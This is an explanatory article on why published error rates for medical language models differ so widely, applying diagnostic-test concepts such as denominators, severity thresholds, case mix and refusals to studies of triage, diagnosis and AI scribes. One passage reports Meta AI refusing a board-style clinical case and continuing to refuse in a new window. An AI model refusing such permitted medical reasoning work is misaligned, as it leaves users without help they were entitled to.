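# Why published error rates for medical language models vary so widely

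## What an error rate measures, and what diagnostic test research offers

Large language models are AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Doctors consult them for second opinions, and patients ask them what a symptom means and whether it can wait. To test how trustworthy the answers are, researchers run the models on medical cases and publish an error rate, which is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error. The published rates run from a few percent to more than half, sometimes for the same model. Both the quality of the models and the design of the studies vary, and a reader cannot tell from the percentage alone which of these explains it.

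Prominent error figures vary widely and come from different kinds of study. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) scored models on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot for consumers, on written patient cases, work that Mount Sinai described in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), which later ran the same cases on other models, gives that study's headline figure as 51.6%. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* (Shan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies that compared models with clinicians.

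| Work | Published figure | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| NOHARM | Up to 24.6% | Cases, out of all cases, in which following the model's advice could do severe harm |
| ChatGPT Health study | 52% | Answers to emergency cases that advised less urgent care than the case called for |
| Review by Shan and colleagues | 25% to 97.8% correct | Cases in which the model's first diagnosis was right, for the best model in each study |

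Each of these figures counts something different, so they don't necessarily conflict. The NOHARM figure is a share of all cases, while the ChatGPT Health figure is a share of emergencies only. The review concerns diagnosis, and a model that names the right disease may still wrongly tell the patient to stay at home.

Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests, such as blood tests and scans, had a similar problem decades ago. A test would perform very well in its first studies and then less well in the clinic. While working out why, they developed a set of measures and a list of things that go wrong. Most of the measures and most of the problems also apply to language models.

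### How researchers evaluate a diagnostic test

*Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) describes the basic study design, which compares two results for each patient. In one of its examples, the elbow extension test, a doctor asks a patient with an injured elbow to straighten the arm fully. This is the index test, the test being evaluated. The target condition, which the test should detect, is a fracture. The reference standard, whose result is taken as the right answer, is an X-ray. Many authors call the reference standard the gold standard, though it can be wrong.

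Suppose that 1,000 patients with injured elbows go through both procedures. The numbers here are invented.

| | Fracture on X-ray | No fracture on X-ray | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot straighten elbow (positive test) | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Can straighten elbow (negative test) | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

This is a two-by-two table, and all the usual measures are calculated from it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test detects, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly clears, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Feinstein's *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests* traces both terms to Yerushalmy's 1947 paper *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, which was largely about X-rays. Prevalence is the share of patients who have the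 condition, 10% in this group. The positive predictive value is the chance that a patient with a positive result has a fracture, here 80 of 170, or 47%. The negative predictive value is the chance that a patient with a negative result has no fracture, here 810 of 830, or just under 98%.

The error rate of this test depends on which patients are in the denominator. The test misses 20% of fractures and raises a false alarm in 10% of the elbows that are not broken. It is wrong for 11% of all patients, about 53% of those with a positive result, and about 2.4% of those with a negative one. All five figures are correct and describe the same test on the same group of people, so error rates can range from about 2% to 53% without any difference in quality.

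Positive predictive value also depends on prevalence. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same but only 10 patients in 1,000 have a fracture, the test finds 8 of them and raises 99 false alarms, so its positive predictive value drops from 47% to about 7%. Overall accuracy hardly changes, and it can be high even for a useless test, since a doctor who never diagnosed a fracture would be right 99% of the time. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) give the same warning for language models in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*. If 5% of medical notes record a condition, a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate and misses every case. Kohn and colleagues find overall accuracy so unhelpful that they decline to discuss it.

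Predictive values also mislead when researchers choose how many sick people to include. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of spinal epidural abscess, a dangerous infection near the spinal cord, that compared 63 patients with the abscess to 126 patients with back pain from other causes. Five patients with an abscess and one without had the "classic triad" of fever, spine pain and nerve symptoms, so the investigators reported a positive predictive value of five in six, or 83%. But abscess patients made up a third of the study only because the investigators had picked two controls for each case. The triad was ten times as common in patients with an abscess as in those without. If 1% of emergency patients with back pain had the infection, that ratio would give a predictive value of about 9%.

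### Bias, applicability and chance

A figure can be misleading in more than one way, and the remedies differ. Kohn and colleagues define bias as any systematic deviation of an estimate from the true value. If the radiologist knows that the patient could not straighten the elbow, and so looks harder for a crack, the X-ray findings will agree with the elbow test more often than they should. The study's estimate will then be wrong, and a larger study run in the same way would estimate the same wrong value more precisely.

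A study can be unbiased and still have limited applicability. A faultless study in a hospital fracture clinic may estimate the test's sensitivity there exactly, but a school nurse could still be wrong to rely on that estimate, because the children who come to the nurse have milder injuries. *Assessing risk of bias and applicability* (Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022), a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviewers of test studies, recommends a checklist called QUADAS-2, which covers risk of bias and applicability separately. *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) presents an updated version.

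Chance also affects measured error rates. Missing 20 of 100 fractures gives a miss rate of 20%, but the data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 29% (a 95% confidence interval, the usual way to express this uncertainty). With 200 missed out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 18% to 23%. Studying more patients reduces this uncertainty but doesn't solve either of the other two problems.

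Disputes about language models often confuse bias with applicability. The objection that nobody talks to a chatbot in exam questions may be about applicability, since the published error rate could still be accurate for exam questions. To show bias, a critic would have to show that the rate is wrong even for exam questions.

### Three old criticisms

The criticism about case mix, the make-up of the cases by disease, severity and difficulty, goes back to David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein. Their 1978 paper, *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, tried to explain why so many tests had looked promising at first but proved worthless. One of their two explanations was that investigators had studied too narrow a range of people, both with and without the disease. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith,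 Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain that tests mostly go wrong on people near the borderline between sick and well, so a study with few such people makes the test look better. Their hypothetical test for bacterial infection reaches 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity when researchers compare hospital patients who have the infection with people from an orthopaedic clinic, but 72% and 92% in the general population. For a family doctor whose patients have a 10% chance of infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time with the first pair of figures and half the time with the second. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the term spectrum "effect" to "bias" because performance really does vary between groups. On that view, much of the problem is whether the results apply to other groups, which seems right as long as researchers say plainly whom they studied.

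Verification bias can arise when a test's result affects who gets the reference standard. If doctors X-ray mainly the patients who fail the elbow test, and the study includes only patients with an X-ray, it leaves out most of the fractures the test missed. Sensitivity then comes out too high and specificity too low. The best-known treatment of the problem, published by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes in 1983, corrects for this by taking the share of diseased patients among the verified positives, and separately among the verified negatives, and applying each share to the unverified patients with the same result. The correction works if the test result alone decided who was checked. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that if other information about the patient also played a part, the predictive values used in the correction are inaccurate. Kohn and colleagues give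 an extreme example, a study of 1,366 children who had all had their appendix removed. Children without pain in the lower right of the belly seldom have this surgery, so the study included few of them. The pain was present in 96% of the children with appendicitis and 95% of those without, which makes it look useless as a sign.

The reference standard can also be wrong. Statisticians were studying this problem by the 1960s, when Buck and Gart (1966), in *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies*, examined how agreement between two tests depends on prevalence. A perfect test, judged against a reference that mislabels 5 patients in 100, will show a 5% error rate. In practice the distortion can be much larger. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, reanalysed a study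 that judged a cell test for precancerous changes against biopsy, which was itself only 74% sensitive and 91% specific. The raw sensitivity of the cell test was 65%. One correction raised it to 89% and another lowered it to 50%; the first had done better in their simulations. Both corrections assume that, given the patient's true state, the test and the biopsy err independently. If they tend to err on the same patients, they agree more often and the test looks better than it is.

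On a related point, Ransohoff and Feinstein also insisted in 1978 that investigators interpret the test and establish the true diagnosis independently. When the test helps decide the diagnosis, the study partly compares the test with itself, and methodologists call the result incorporation bias.

### The language model as the index test

Begg and McNeil (1988) listed biases that threaten studies of new radiologic tests, including incomplete verification, the lack of a definitive reference test and variation between patients. Comparing the parts of a radiologic test study with those of a chatbot study helps show whether the same biases apply to both. The chatbot in this comparison does triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care.

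| Element | Elbow study | Chatbot triage study |
|---|---|---|
| Index test | Straightening the elbow | The model together with its prompt, settings, tools and answer format |
| Target condition | Fracture | Need for emergency care |
| Reference standard | X-ray | Urgency level set by a panel of physicians |
| Positive result | Elbow does not straighten | Advice to go to the emergency department |
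| False negative | Missed fracture | Emergency sent to less urgent care (under-triage) |
| False positive | False alarm | Lesser problem sent to the emergency department (over-triage) |
| Prevalence | Share of patients with a fracture | Share of emergencies among the chosen cases |

Diagnostic test research fits a question this narrow almost exactly. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) uses four levels of urgency and defines emergency under-triage as the share of emergency trials in which the chatbot picked one of the three lower levels. Since no level is higher than emergency, the chatbot either classifies an emergency correctly or under-triages it. The under-triage rate is therefore 100% minus sensitivity, and a rate of 20% is the same measurement as the 20% of fractures missed in the elbow table.

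The criticisms of diagnostic test studies also apply to evaluations of language models. Evaluators who take their cases from textbooks get few borderline patients. A hospital that reviews only the answers that staff complain about has a verification problem. Reference standards also vary. Shan and colleagues found that the "standard answer" in their 30 studies could be the final diagnosis in a patient's record or a published case report, an answer that the case writers had set in advance, or the opinion of experienced specialists. Their range from 25% to 97.8% therefore combines results based on different definitions of a correct answer, from studies that also differ in other ways.

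### Where the comparison fits badly

A test of whether a patient can straighten an elbow has two possible results. A model asked how to manage a patient may write a page of advice, and different advice could be just as good. McKinney and colleagues accept that free text may have no single correct output, and suggest that graders score it against a list of criteria or compare it with an exemplar. Even when the model gives only a diagnosis, the older methods fit poorly, because it chooses from thousands of diseases that have no natural order, and Kohn and colleagues explicitly exclude tests with more than two unordered results.

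Part of the two-by-two table can still be used. Wu and colleagues had specialists rate 4,249 possible actions for 100 core cases, then measured recall (the share of appropriate actions that a model recommended) and precision (the share of its recommendations that were appropriate). These are the same measures as sensitivity and positive predictive value. Specificity is harder to calculate because it requires a count of all the inappropriate actions that the model did not recommend, which is endless without a fixed list. Researchers can also split the task. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025) describes work on AI-written radiology reports in which researchers used sensitivity and specificity to assess whether the report caught an abnormality, and judged the quality of the text separately.

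Errors also vary in severity. Sending a patient with a heart attack home is worse than sending them to a doctor tomorrow, but a two-by-two table counts each as one miss. The psychiatric triage study numbers its levels from 1 to 4 and subtracts the right level from the chatbot's, so these mistakes would score −3 and −1. When the scores are averaged, an over-triage of one level and an under-triage of one level cancel out, so the study also reports the absolute size of the error. Diagnostic researchers are familiar with graded results; lung scans for blood clots, for example, traditionally have five levels, from normal to high probability. But they have seldom had to grade the harm in a piece of advice.

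The model's output also varies from run to run. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same asthma emergency 25 times, with the same four lettered options, and the model chose the emergency option four times. For this model, the case therefore has its own rate, whereas the elbow had a single result. Physical tests vary too, which is why Usher-Smith and colleagues want authors to report how reproducible a test is, but few vary this much. Repeating one case 25 times is also different from testing 25 patients, because it provides a lot of information about that case and almost none about others.

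The most awkward difference is that the test itself can change. In the same experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose emergency care in 0 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, but recommended it in 25 of 25 when it could answer freely. If the prompt and answer format are part of the index test, these are two different tests, and an error rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro on this case is incomplete without them. Chatbots also change over time. The elbow test will be the same next year, but companies update their chatbots often, and Mount Sinai cautions that its researchers assessed ChatGPT Health at a single point in time. Of the 30 studies that Shan and colleagues reviewed, 12 gave neither the model's version nor the date it was used, so readers can't tell exactly what their accuracy figures describe.

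Diagnostic test research appears to cover only part of what language models produce. *Development and evaluation of large-language models (LLMs) for oncology*, a review of cancer research, sorts evaluations into five kinds and calls only one of them "diagnostic-like". The others include ratings on scales the researchers devised themselves. Shan and colleagues had a related difficulty in judging the quality of their studies. They used a checklist made for prediction models and dropped some of its questions as irrelevant to generative AI.

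The questions asked in diagnostic test research still seem useful for evaluating language models, even when sensitivity and specificity do not apply. McKinney and colleagues cover multi-turn conversations and models that carry out whole tasks, which do not fit a two-by-two table, and still observe that evaluation "often returns to familiar items", including the research question and the choice of reference standard. A model that summarises hospital records may have no sensitivity worth calculating, but it still matters whether the records were short and tidy or contained years of contradictory notes, and whether the person who scored the summaries had the original record or only a general sense of what a good summary looks like. If that person checked only the summaries that seemed odd, fluent summaries with a wrong drug dose were counted as correct.

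## Deciding what counts as an error, and out of how many

To calculate an error rate, an evaluator has to decide what counts as an error and what to divide the count by. Suppose a clinic reviews 100 notes from an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note for the doctor to sign. Each note contains 50 statements. The reviewers find 60 wrong statements, spread over 35 notes, and 10 of the notes contain a major error, such as a wrong drug dose. In this invented example, 1.2% of statements are wrong, 35% of notes contain an error, and 10% of notes contain a major error.

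| What the clinic counts | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements, out of all statements | 60 of 5,000 | 1.2% |
| Notes with at least one wrong statement | 35 of 100 | 35% |
| Notes with a major error | 10 of 100 | 10% |

As with the elbow test, all of these figures are correct, so the company that sells the scribe could advertise the 1.2% and a critic could cite the 35%.

### Wrong statements and missing ones

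A note can include something false or leave out something important. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and checked the notes for both kinds of error. Two scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the doctor said that an examination would normally come next but wasn't possible, and the note still included an examination section describing the patient's rash.

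Of the 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one error that remained after the researchers' checks. Some of these errors were invented patient identities and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided. Excluding them lowers the rate to 24.8%, which is probably the more relevant figure for a hospital that plans to connect its scribe to its records.

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for different kinds of error. *Beyond human ears* (2025), an article on the risks of AI scribes, notes that some studies count only factual inaccuracies, while others include inconsistencies and omissions. Differences like this may help explain the range of published hallucination rates, which *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives as 1.47% to 61.6%.

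Omissions are harder to count than false statements, because the evaluator needs some idea of what the note should have contained. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked doctors whether a draft left out anything they would have written themselves, so the standard varied from doctor to doctor. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes and omissions in 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. These percentages can't be meaningfully added, because they have different denominators. The omission rate is likely to be low for almost any scribe, since much of what people say in a consultation doesn't belong in a note.

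*Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson and colleagues, 2025) instead used the key clinical elements of each visit as the denominator. Five scribes omitted or wrongly recorded an average of 26.3% of these elements, and about three-quarters of all the errors were omissions. The products and visits differed from those of Asgari and colleagues, but the choice of denominator probably accounts for much of the gap in error rates.

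### How serious an error has to be

Most evaluators also set a severity threshold. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, doctors at a Californian health system reviewed 356 AI drafts of their own notes and rated each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm). They had some concern about 32% of the notes, but only 5.3% contained an error rated 4 or 5. Taylor and colleagues concluded that 94.7% of the notes were free from significant errors because they counted only errors rated 4 or 5 as significant.

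The researchers' examples of a rating of 0, the lowest on the scale, include a note with advice on substance abuse that the doctor had never discussed. Their results put ratings of 0 in the same row as "no concerns", so invented advice like this seems not to have counted as an error.

The hallucination rate reported by Asgari and colleagues also depends on how severe an error must be to count. According to a summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 44% of the hallucinations were significant, meaning that they could affect the patient's diagnosis or management. Counting only those lowers the rate from 1.47% of sentences to about 0.65%.

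Fox and colleagues measured how much the error rate depends on the standard for counting an error. They used AI models to propose possible errors and then to try to refute them. Under a strict instruction to reject any possible error it could defensibly reject, the reviewing model upheld 9.3% of 1,295. Under a lenient instruction, the same model upheld 79.0% with the same evidence. The share of sampled notes counted as containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard.

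The strict standard excluded real mistakes as well as false alarms. A doctor on the team looked at nine candidate errors that the AI reviewers had rated important but rejected, for reasons such as documentation convention or lack of consequence. Without knowing which candidates the reviewers had upheld, the doctor judged all nine to be real failures. The published 31.3% therefore counts only errors that are hard to excuse, and a hospital that wants to know how often its doctors will have to correct something should expect a higher figure.

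### Unsafe advice: how NOHARM scores harm

When the model gives advice, the evaluator has to decide what a good doctor would have recommended and how much harm departing from that recommendation could do. NOHARM, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, does this in unusual detail. For its cases, the researchers chose 100 electronic consultations between primary care doctors and specialists at Stanford, ten in each of ten specialties, and edited them to conceal the patients' identities.

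To list what a model might recommend, they then asked eight language models for both good and bad recommendations on every case. This produced 17,278 options, which they reduced to 4,249 by merging duplicates. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each option from 1 to 9, which gives the benchmark's 12,747 expert annotations.

| Rating of the action | What the model should do | Error if it does otherwise |
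|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | Recommend it | Omission: severe at 9, moderate at 8, mild at 7 |
| 6, 5 or 4 | Either, since the benefit is uncertain | None |
| 3, 2 or 1 | Not recommend it | Commission: mild at 3, moderate at 2, severe at 1 |

For a simple urinary infection, for example, a urine test and a standard antibiotic are appropriate, while opioids for the pain are inappropriate. An error is severe only if all three doctors put it in the severe category. If they disagree, it moves down a level, so leaving out an action that two doctors rated 9 and one rated 8 is a moderate error. Under a majority rule, more errors in the same answers would have been classed as severe.

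A case counts towards the headline rate if the answer contains at least one severe error. In the latest version, the worst system's rate was 24.6% and the best system's was 2.9%. Wu and colleagues caution that these rates describe their selected cases and scoring list, and do not estimate how often patients come to harm.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and the scoring helps explain why. A model makes a severe omission whenever it leaves out an action that all three doctors considered critical. The other severe errors require it to recommend something that all three considered dangerous, which models seem to do much less often. Longer answers covered more of the appropriate actions, so length also affects the number of omissions. An AI grader searches the answer for each action on the list, and the researchers acknowledge that it may count a step as missing when the answer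 implied it without stating it. If a model writes "treat as a simple urinary infection", a doctor would assume antibiotics, but the grader might mark them as missing.

The researchers also scored a plan of doing nothing, which led to severe harm in 37% of cases. An empty plan can't recommend anything dangerous, so all of these errors are omissions, and 37% must be the share of cases that had a critical action to miss. An omission rate calculated over only those cases would be much higher. If four-fifths of the worst system's severe errors were omissions, it missed a critical action in about 20 of every 100 cases, which is more than half of the 37 that had one.

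### Why the NOHARM headline changed

Different versions of the NOHARM paper give different headline figures.

| Version | Systems | Tasks | Highest rate of severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 31 models | 100 cases | 22.2% |
| Later | 28 models | 1,100 tasks | 22.6% |
| July 2026 | 20 models and 4 clinical search tools | 1,100 tasks | 24.6% |

This does not necessarily mean that safety has gradually declined, because the headline has always been an "up to" figure, the rate of the worst system in the study, and the researchers changed the set of systems each time. Adding or dropping one weak model can raise or lower that figure even if every other model stays the same. Comparing versions is informative only for a model that appears in both, under the same prompt and scoring.

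The larger number of tasks also adds less information than it seems to. The 1,100 tasks are the original 100 cases plus ten variants of each, with small changes that specialists thought shouldn't affect the right advice. A model that fails a case tends to fail its variants too. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.85 between results on the same case. By the usual formula for clustered data, this makes the 1,100 tasks worth roughly 115 to 185 independent ones. The researchers account for this by treating the original case as the unit when they calculate their confidence intervals.

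### How closely the answer has to match

An evaluator of diagnoses has to decide how closely an answer must match the correct one. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a strict rule. The study gave four models one case of each of 40 rare diseases that orthopaedic surgeons may encounter. It asked for one main diagnosis and five alternatives, but counted only the main diagnosis. That diagnosis also had to be at the right level of detail, so "dystonia" was wrong when the answer was "primary hereditary dystonia". "Hereditary spinocerebellar ataxia" was also wrong when the answer was "spinocerebellar ataxia", which seems harsh, since doctors normally use "spinocerebellar ataxia" for a group of inherited diseases.

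Under this rule, ChatGPT-5.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got 36 of 40 cases right, an error rate of 10%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 got 27 right, an error rate of 32.5%. If the right answer could appear anywhere in a model's list, Claude's error rate would be 7.5% or lower, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's would still be 10%. Claude listed the right disease among its five alternatives for some of the cases it got wrong, including one of asphyxiating thoracic dystrophy, but the other two did not do so for any of theirs. The difference is perhaps one or two cases, which is weak evidence about which model is better, but the researchers used it to break the tie when they chose a model for the next stage of their study.

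Strict scoring was justified because the researchers also tested 42 orthopaedic doctors on the same cases, and each doctor gave only one diagnosis per case. Allowing the models six attempts would have made the comparison unfair.

Shujaat, Riaz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks*, reviewed 16 studies of diseases of the mouth and jaw. They found that models generally did better when the right diagnosis could appear anywhere among the top few than when it had to come first. The reviewers treat these as separate outcomes and decline to calculate one overall accuracy. A list that contains the right disease may be useful to a specialist who can order tests to rule out the others, but it is of little use to a patient at home.

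### All-or-nothing scoring in PrIME-LLM

Scoring is stricter still when a question has several right answers and the model must find them all. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolds in stages, with questions about which diseases could explain the symptoms (the differential diagnosis), which tests to order, what the final diagnosis is and how to treat it. The researchers gave an answer full credit only if it included all the right options and none of the wrong ones, and they defined the failure rate as the share of questions without full credit. For differential diagnosis, this rate often exceeded 80%.

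With partial credit, the same models scored much higher, with average accuracy between 81% and 90% across all questions. Differential diagnosis was still their weakest area, but in the researchers' regression, accuracy there was only about 8 percentage points lower than on questions about which tests to order.

A model can have both a high failure rate and a high partial score on the same test. Suppose each question has ten options and the model judges each option correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all ten right is 0.85^10, or about 20%. If one wrong judgment fails the whole question, the model would fail about 80% of the questions while judging about 85% of the options correctly.

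The news site TechTarget reported that the models were "unable to provide appropriate differential diagnoses more than 80% of the time". This overstates the result, because the scoring counts a list with four of the five right diseases as a failure, and many doctors would consider that list appropriate. The strict rule is defensible because the missing disease could be the dangerous one. But the rule treats every missing disease alike, so a high failure rate doesn't show how often the models missed a dangerous one.

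Rao and colleagues also combine the results into a single score, PrIME-LLM. They plot a model's accuracy on five kinds of question along the axes of a radar chart, join the points, and divide the area of the shape by the area for a perfect model. Scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. The researchers argue that this wider spread reveals differences between models that plain accuracy hides.

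Most of the extra spread in PrIME-LLM scores seems to come from scoring by area. The area of a shape grows with the square of its width, so a model with 85% accuracy on all five kinds of question would score 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72. Squaring the accuracy range of 0.81 to 0.90 gives 0.66 to 0.81, close to the range of published scores. Ranking the models by accuracy also gives almost the same order as ranking them by PrIME-LLM score (rank correlation 0.98). A PrIME-LLM score of 0.72 therefore doesn't mean that the model got 28% of its answers wrong.

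### Statements, notes and patients

Whether errors are counted per statement or per note can matter as much as how an error is defined. If 1.2% of statements are wrong and the errors occur independently, a note of 10 statements has an 11% chance of containing at least one error, a note of 50 has a 45% chance, and a note of 100 has a 70% chance. In the clinic at the start of this section, only 35% of the notes had an error, because some notes had several. A scribe that writes longer notes can therefore produce more notes with errors even if its statements are just as reliable.

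The same arithmetic brings some published figures closer together. Fox and colleagues found errors in 31.3% of notes, about twenty times the 1.47% of sentences in which Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations. Much of that difference could come from counting notes instead of sentences. If a typical note had 30 sentences, a rate of 1.47% per sentence would mean that up to 36% of notes contained a hallucination. The two studies also counted different kinds of error, so these figures don't show that the scribes were equally good.

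Anderson and colleagues report that 26.3% of key elements were missing or wrong, and that the same notes had an average of 16.4 errors each. The confidence interval printed with that average runs from 9.0 to 11.0 and doesn't contain it, so one of the numbers is probably a mistake. Even with nine errors per note, though, nearly every note probably had at least one. The same scribes' error rate could therefore be given as about a quarter of key elements or close to 100% of notes.

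Counting errors also requires deciding when two findings are the same error. Fox and colleagues searched each note twelve times, mostly for a different kind of failure each time, and several searches could find the same mistake. Their 618 verified findings correspond to about 265 distinct errors by one method of grouping and 352 to 529 by another, so the number of errors per note could be from about 0.5 to 1.1. The share of notes with at least one error is 31.3% however the findings are grouped, which is a good reason to prefer it as the main figure.

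Some studies use the total number of errors as the denominator, so the share that are omissions depends on how many other errors the reviewers counted. Fox and colleagues found that omissions made up 23.1% of the errors they counted, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits. In the same study, 15.4% of notes had an omission, close to the 18% that Taylor and colleagues found. The two studies had quite different standards, so some of this agreement may be coincidence.

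For patients, the risk also accumulates over visits. If 10% of notes contain a major error, someone with five visits in a year has about a 41% chance of getting at least one such note, assuming the errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

### When the model gives no usable answer

Models sometimes refuse to answer a medical question, or answer in a form that can't be scored. Suppose a model receives 100 cases, gives scorable answers to 80 and gets 8 of those wrong. Its error rate is 10% if the denominator is the 80 scored cases, 8% if it is all 100 cases, and 28% if the other 20 cases also count as errors. The 8% figure is the hardest to defend, because it effectively counts those 20 cases as correct.

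Diagnostic test researchers have the same problem with blurred scans and spoiled blood samples. Their "intention-to-diagnose" rule keeps every patient the doctors meant to test in the calculation. A patient with no usable result counts as a missed case if they have the disease and as a false alarm if they don't. The rule is named after the "intention-to-treat" rule in drug trials, which keeps patients in their assigned group even if they never take the drug.

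In the elbow study, for example, a patient who arrives with the arm in a splint can't attempt the test. If 10 of the 100 patients with fractures arrived in splints and the test detected 72 of the other 90, its sensitivity would be 80% among those who took it and 72% by intention to diagnose, which counts all 100. Specificity would fall in the same way if some patients without fractures had splints.

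Counting refusals as errors can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 cases and gets 8 wrong, while a second answers all 100 and gets 12 wrong. The first has the lower error rate if only answered cases count (10% against 12%), but the higher one if refusals count as errors, as they do under intention to diagnose (28% against 12%). The first model may also have refused the hardest cases, in which case its 10% applies only to the easier ones.

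Intention to diagnose is deliberately pessimistic, and it suits some uses better than others. If a hospital's software declines a case and a doctor takes over, the refusal takes some time but may do no harm. It is then most useful to report both the 10% error rate and the 20% refusal rate. For a patient alone at night with chest pain, counting a refusal as a failure is more realistic. Some refusals also contain advice, however. If a chatbot declines to assess the pain but tells the patient to call an ambulance, it has answered a triage question correctly, and the evaluator should score the answer as correct.

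Refusals can have a large effect on error rates in small studies. In *Artificial Intelligence Clinical Reasoning in Board-Style Clinical Vignettes* (2025), Meta AI refused one of the ten written cases and kept refusing after the researchers opened a new window. How that refusal is scored can change the error rate by up to ten percentage points.

Researchers may also remove questions that a model cannot attempt. Rao and colleagues left questions about images out of the scores of models that could not read images. This is fair for comparing reasoning about text, but those models were scored on fewer questions than the rest. Their scores also don't reflect their inability to read images, which would matter to a doctor whose patients have X-rays.

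## Choosing the cases

After defining an error, an evaluator has to choose which cases to give the model. A model may recognise pneumonia reliably in a young man with a fever and a cough, but miss it in an old woman whose only symptom is confusion. Its error rate then depends on how many patients of each kind the test includes.

The overall error rate is a weighted average of the error rates on each type of case:

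overall error rate = sum over all types of (share of cases of that type × error rate on that type)

Suppose a model gets 5% of common cases wrong and 30% of atypical ones, meaning rare diseases or unusual symptoms.

| Case mix | Calculation | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% common, 10% atypical | 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% | 7.5% |
| 20% common, 80% atypical | 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% | 25% |

The second mix more than triples the model's error rate. Testing two models on different mixes can also make the worse one look better. A model that gets 8% of common cases wrong and 40% of atypical ones would have an error rate of 11.2% on the first mix, less than half of the better model's 25% on the second. The fewer scenarios a test contains, the more its result depends on the choice of each one, and the 52% figure for ChatGPT Health comes from only two scenarios.

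### Adapting a result to a clinic's own patients

A clinic can use the same formula to re-weight a published result, keeping the study's error rate for each type but replacing the study's shares with its own. If 3% of its patients are atypical, the expected error rate for the first model is 0.97 × 5% + 0.03 × 30%, or about 5.8%, even if the study reported 25%. This works only if the researchers published an error rate for each type as well as the total.

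Researchers also re-weight results when they have deliberately tested too many people from one group. Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, compared coronavirus antibody tests among 4,185 residents of a German county. Their reference standard was laborious, so they applied it to 430 of the 432 residents with at least one positive antibody test, but to only 426 of the other 3,753. They then counted each of those 426 people as about nine, which restored the original proportions of the two groups.

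Re-weighting relies on the error rate within each type being the same in the clinic as in the study, which may not be true if the types are too coarse. Suppose 90% of the study's common cases were clear-cut, with an error rate of 2%, and 10% were vague, with an error rate of 32%. Together they give the 5% above. If half of the clinic's common cases are vague, its error rate on common cases will be 17%. With 10% atypical cases, its overall error rate will be 18.3%, while re-weighting by "common" and "atypical" alone would predict 7.5%.

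Better types have to reflect whatever makes a case hard, which may be several things at once. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) reports that, in a study of 1,781 women, the accuracy of the cervical smear test varied with the woman's age, her human papillomavirus test result, and the study setting. But finer types leave fewer cases in each, and weighting can't supply an error rate for a type that the study left out. A clinic may also not know its own mix of cases, because doctors often recognise a case as atypical only once they know the diagnosis.

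In *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, Seidel, Steiger and colleagues (2026) built a weighted set of test cases. They started from 3.2 million assessments by Germany's medical on-call service and linked emergency desks, and sorted a random sample of 50,000 into groups of similar patients. For each of 514 groups, they produced one vignette, a short written patient case, with a weight equal to the size of the group. A mistake on a vignette that represents 400 patients therefore counts ten times as much as one on a vignette that represents 40. The researchers dropped groups of fewer than 30 assessments but kept small groups in which every patient was an emergency, because a rule based on size alone would have removed rare but dangerous cases.

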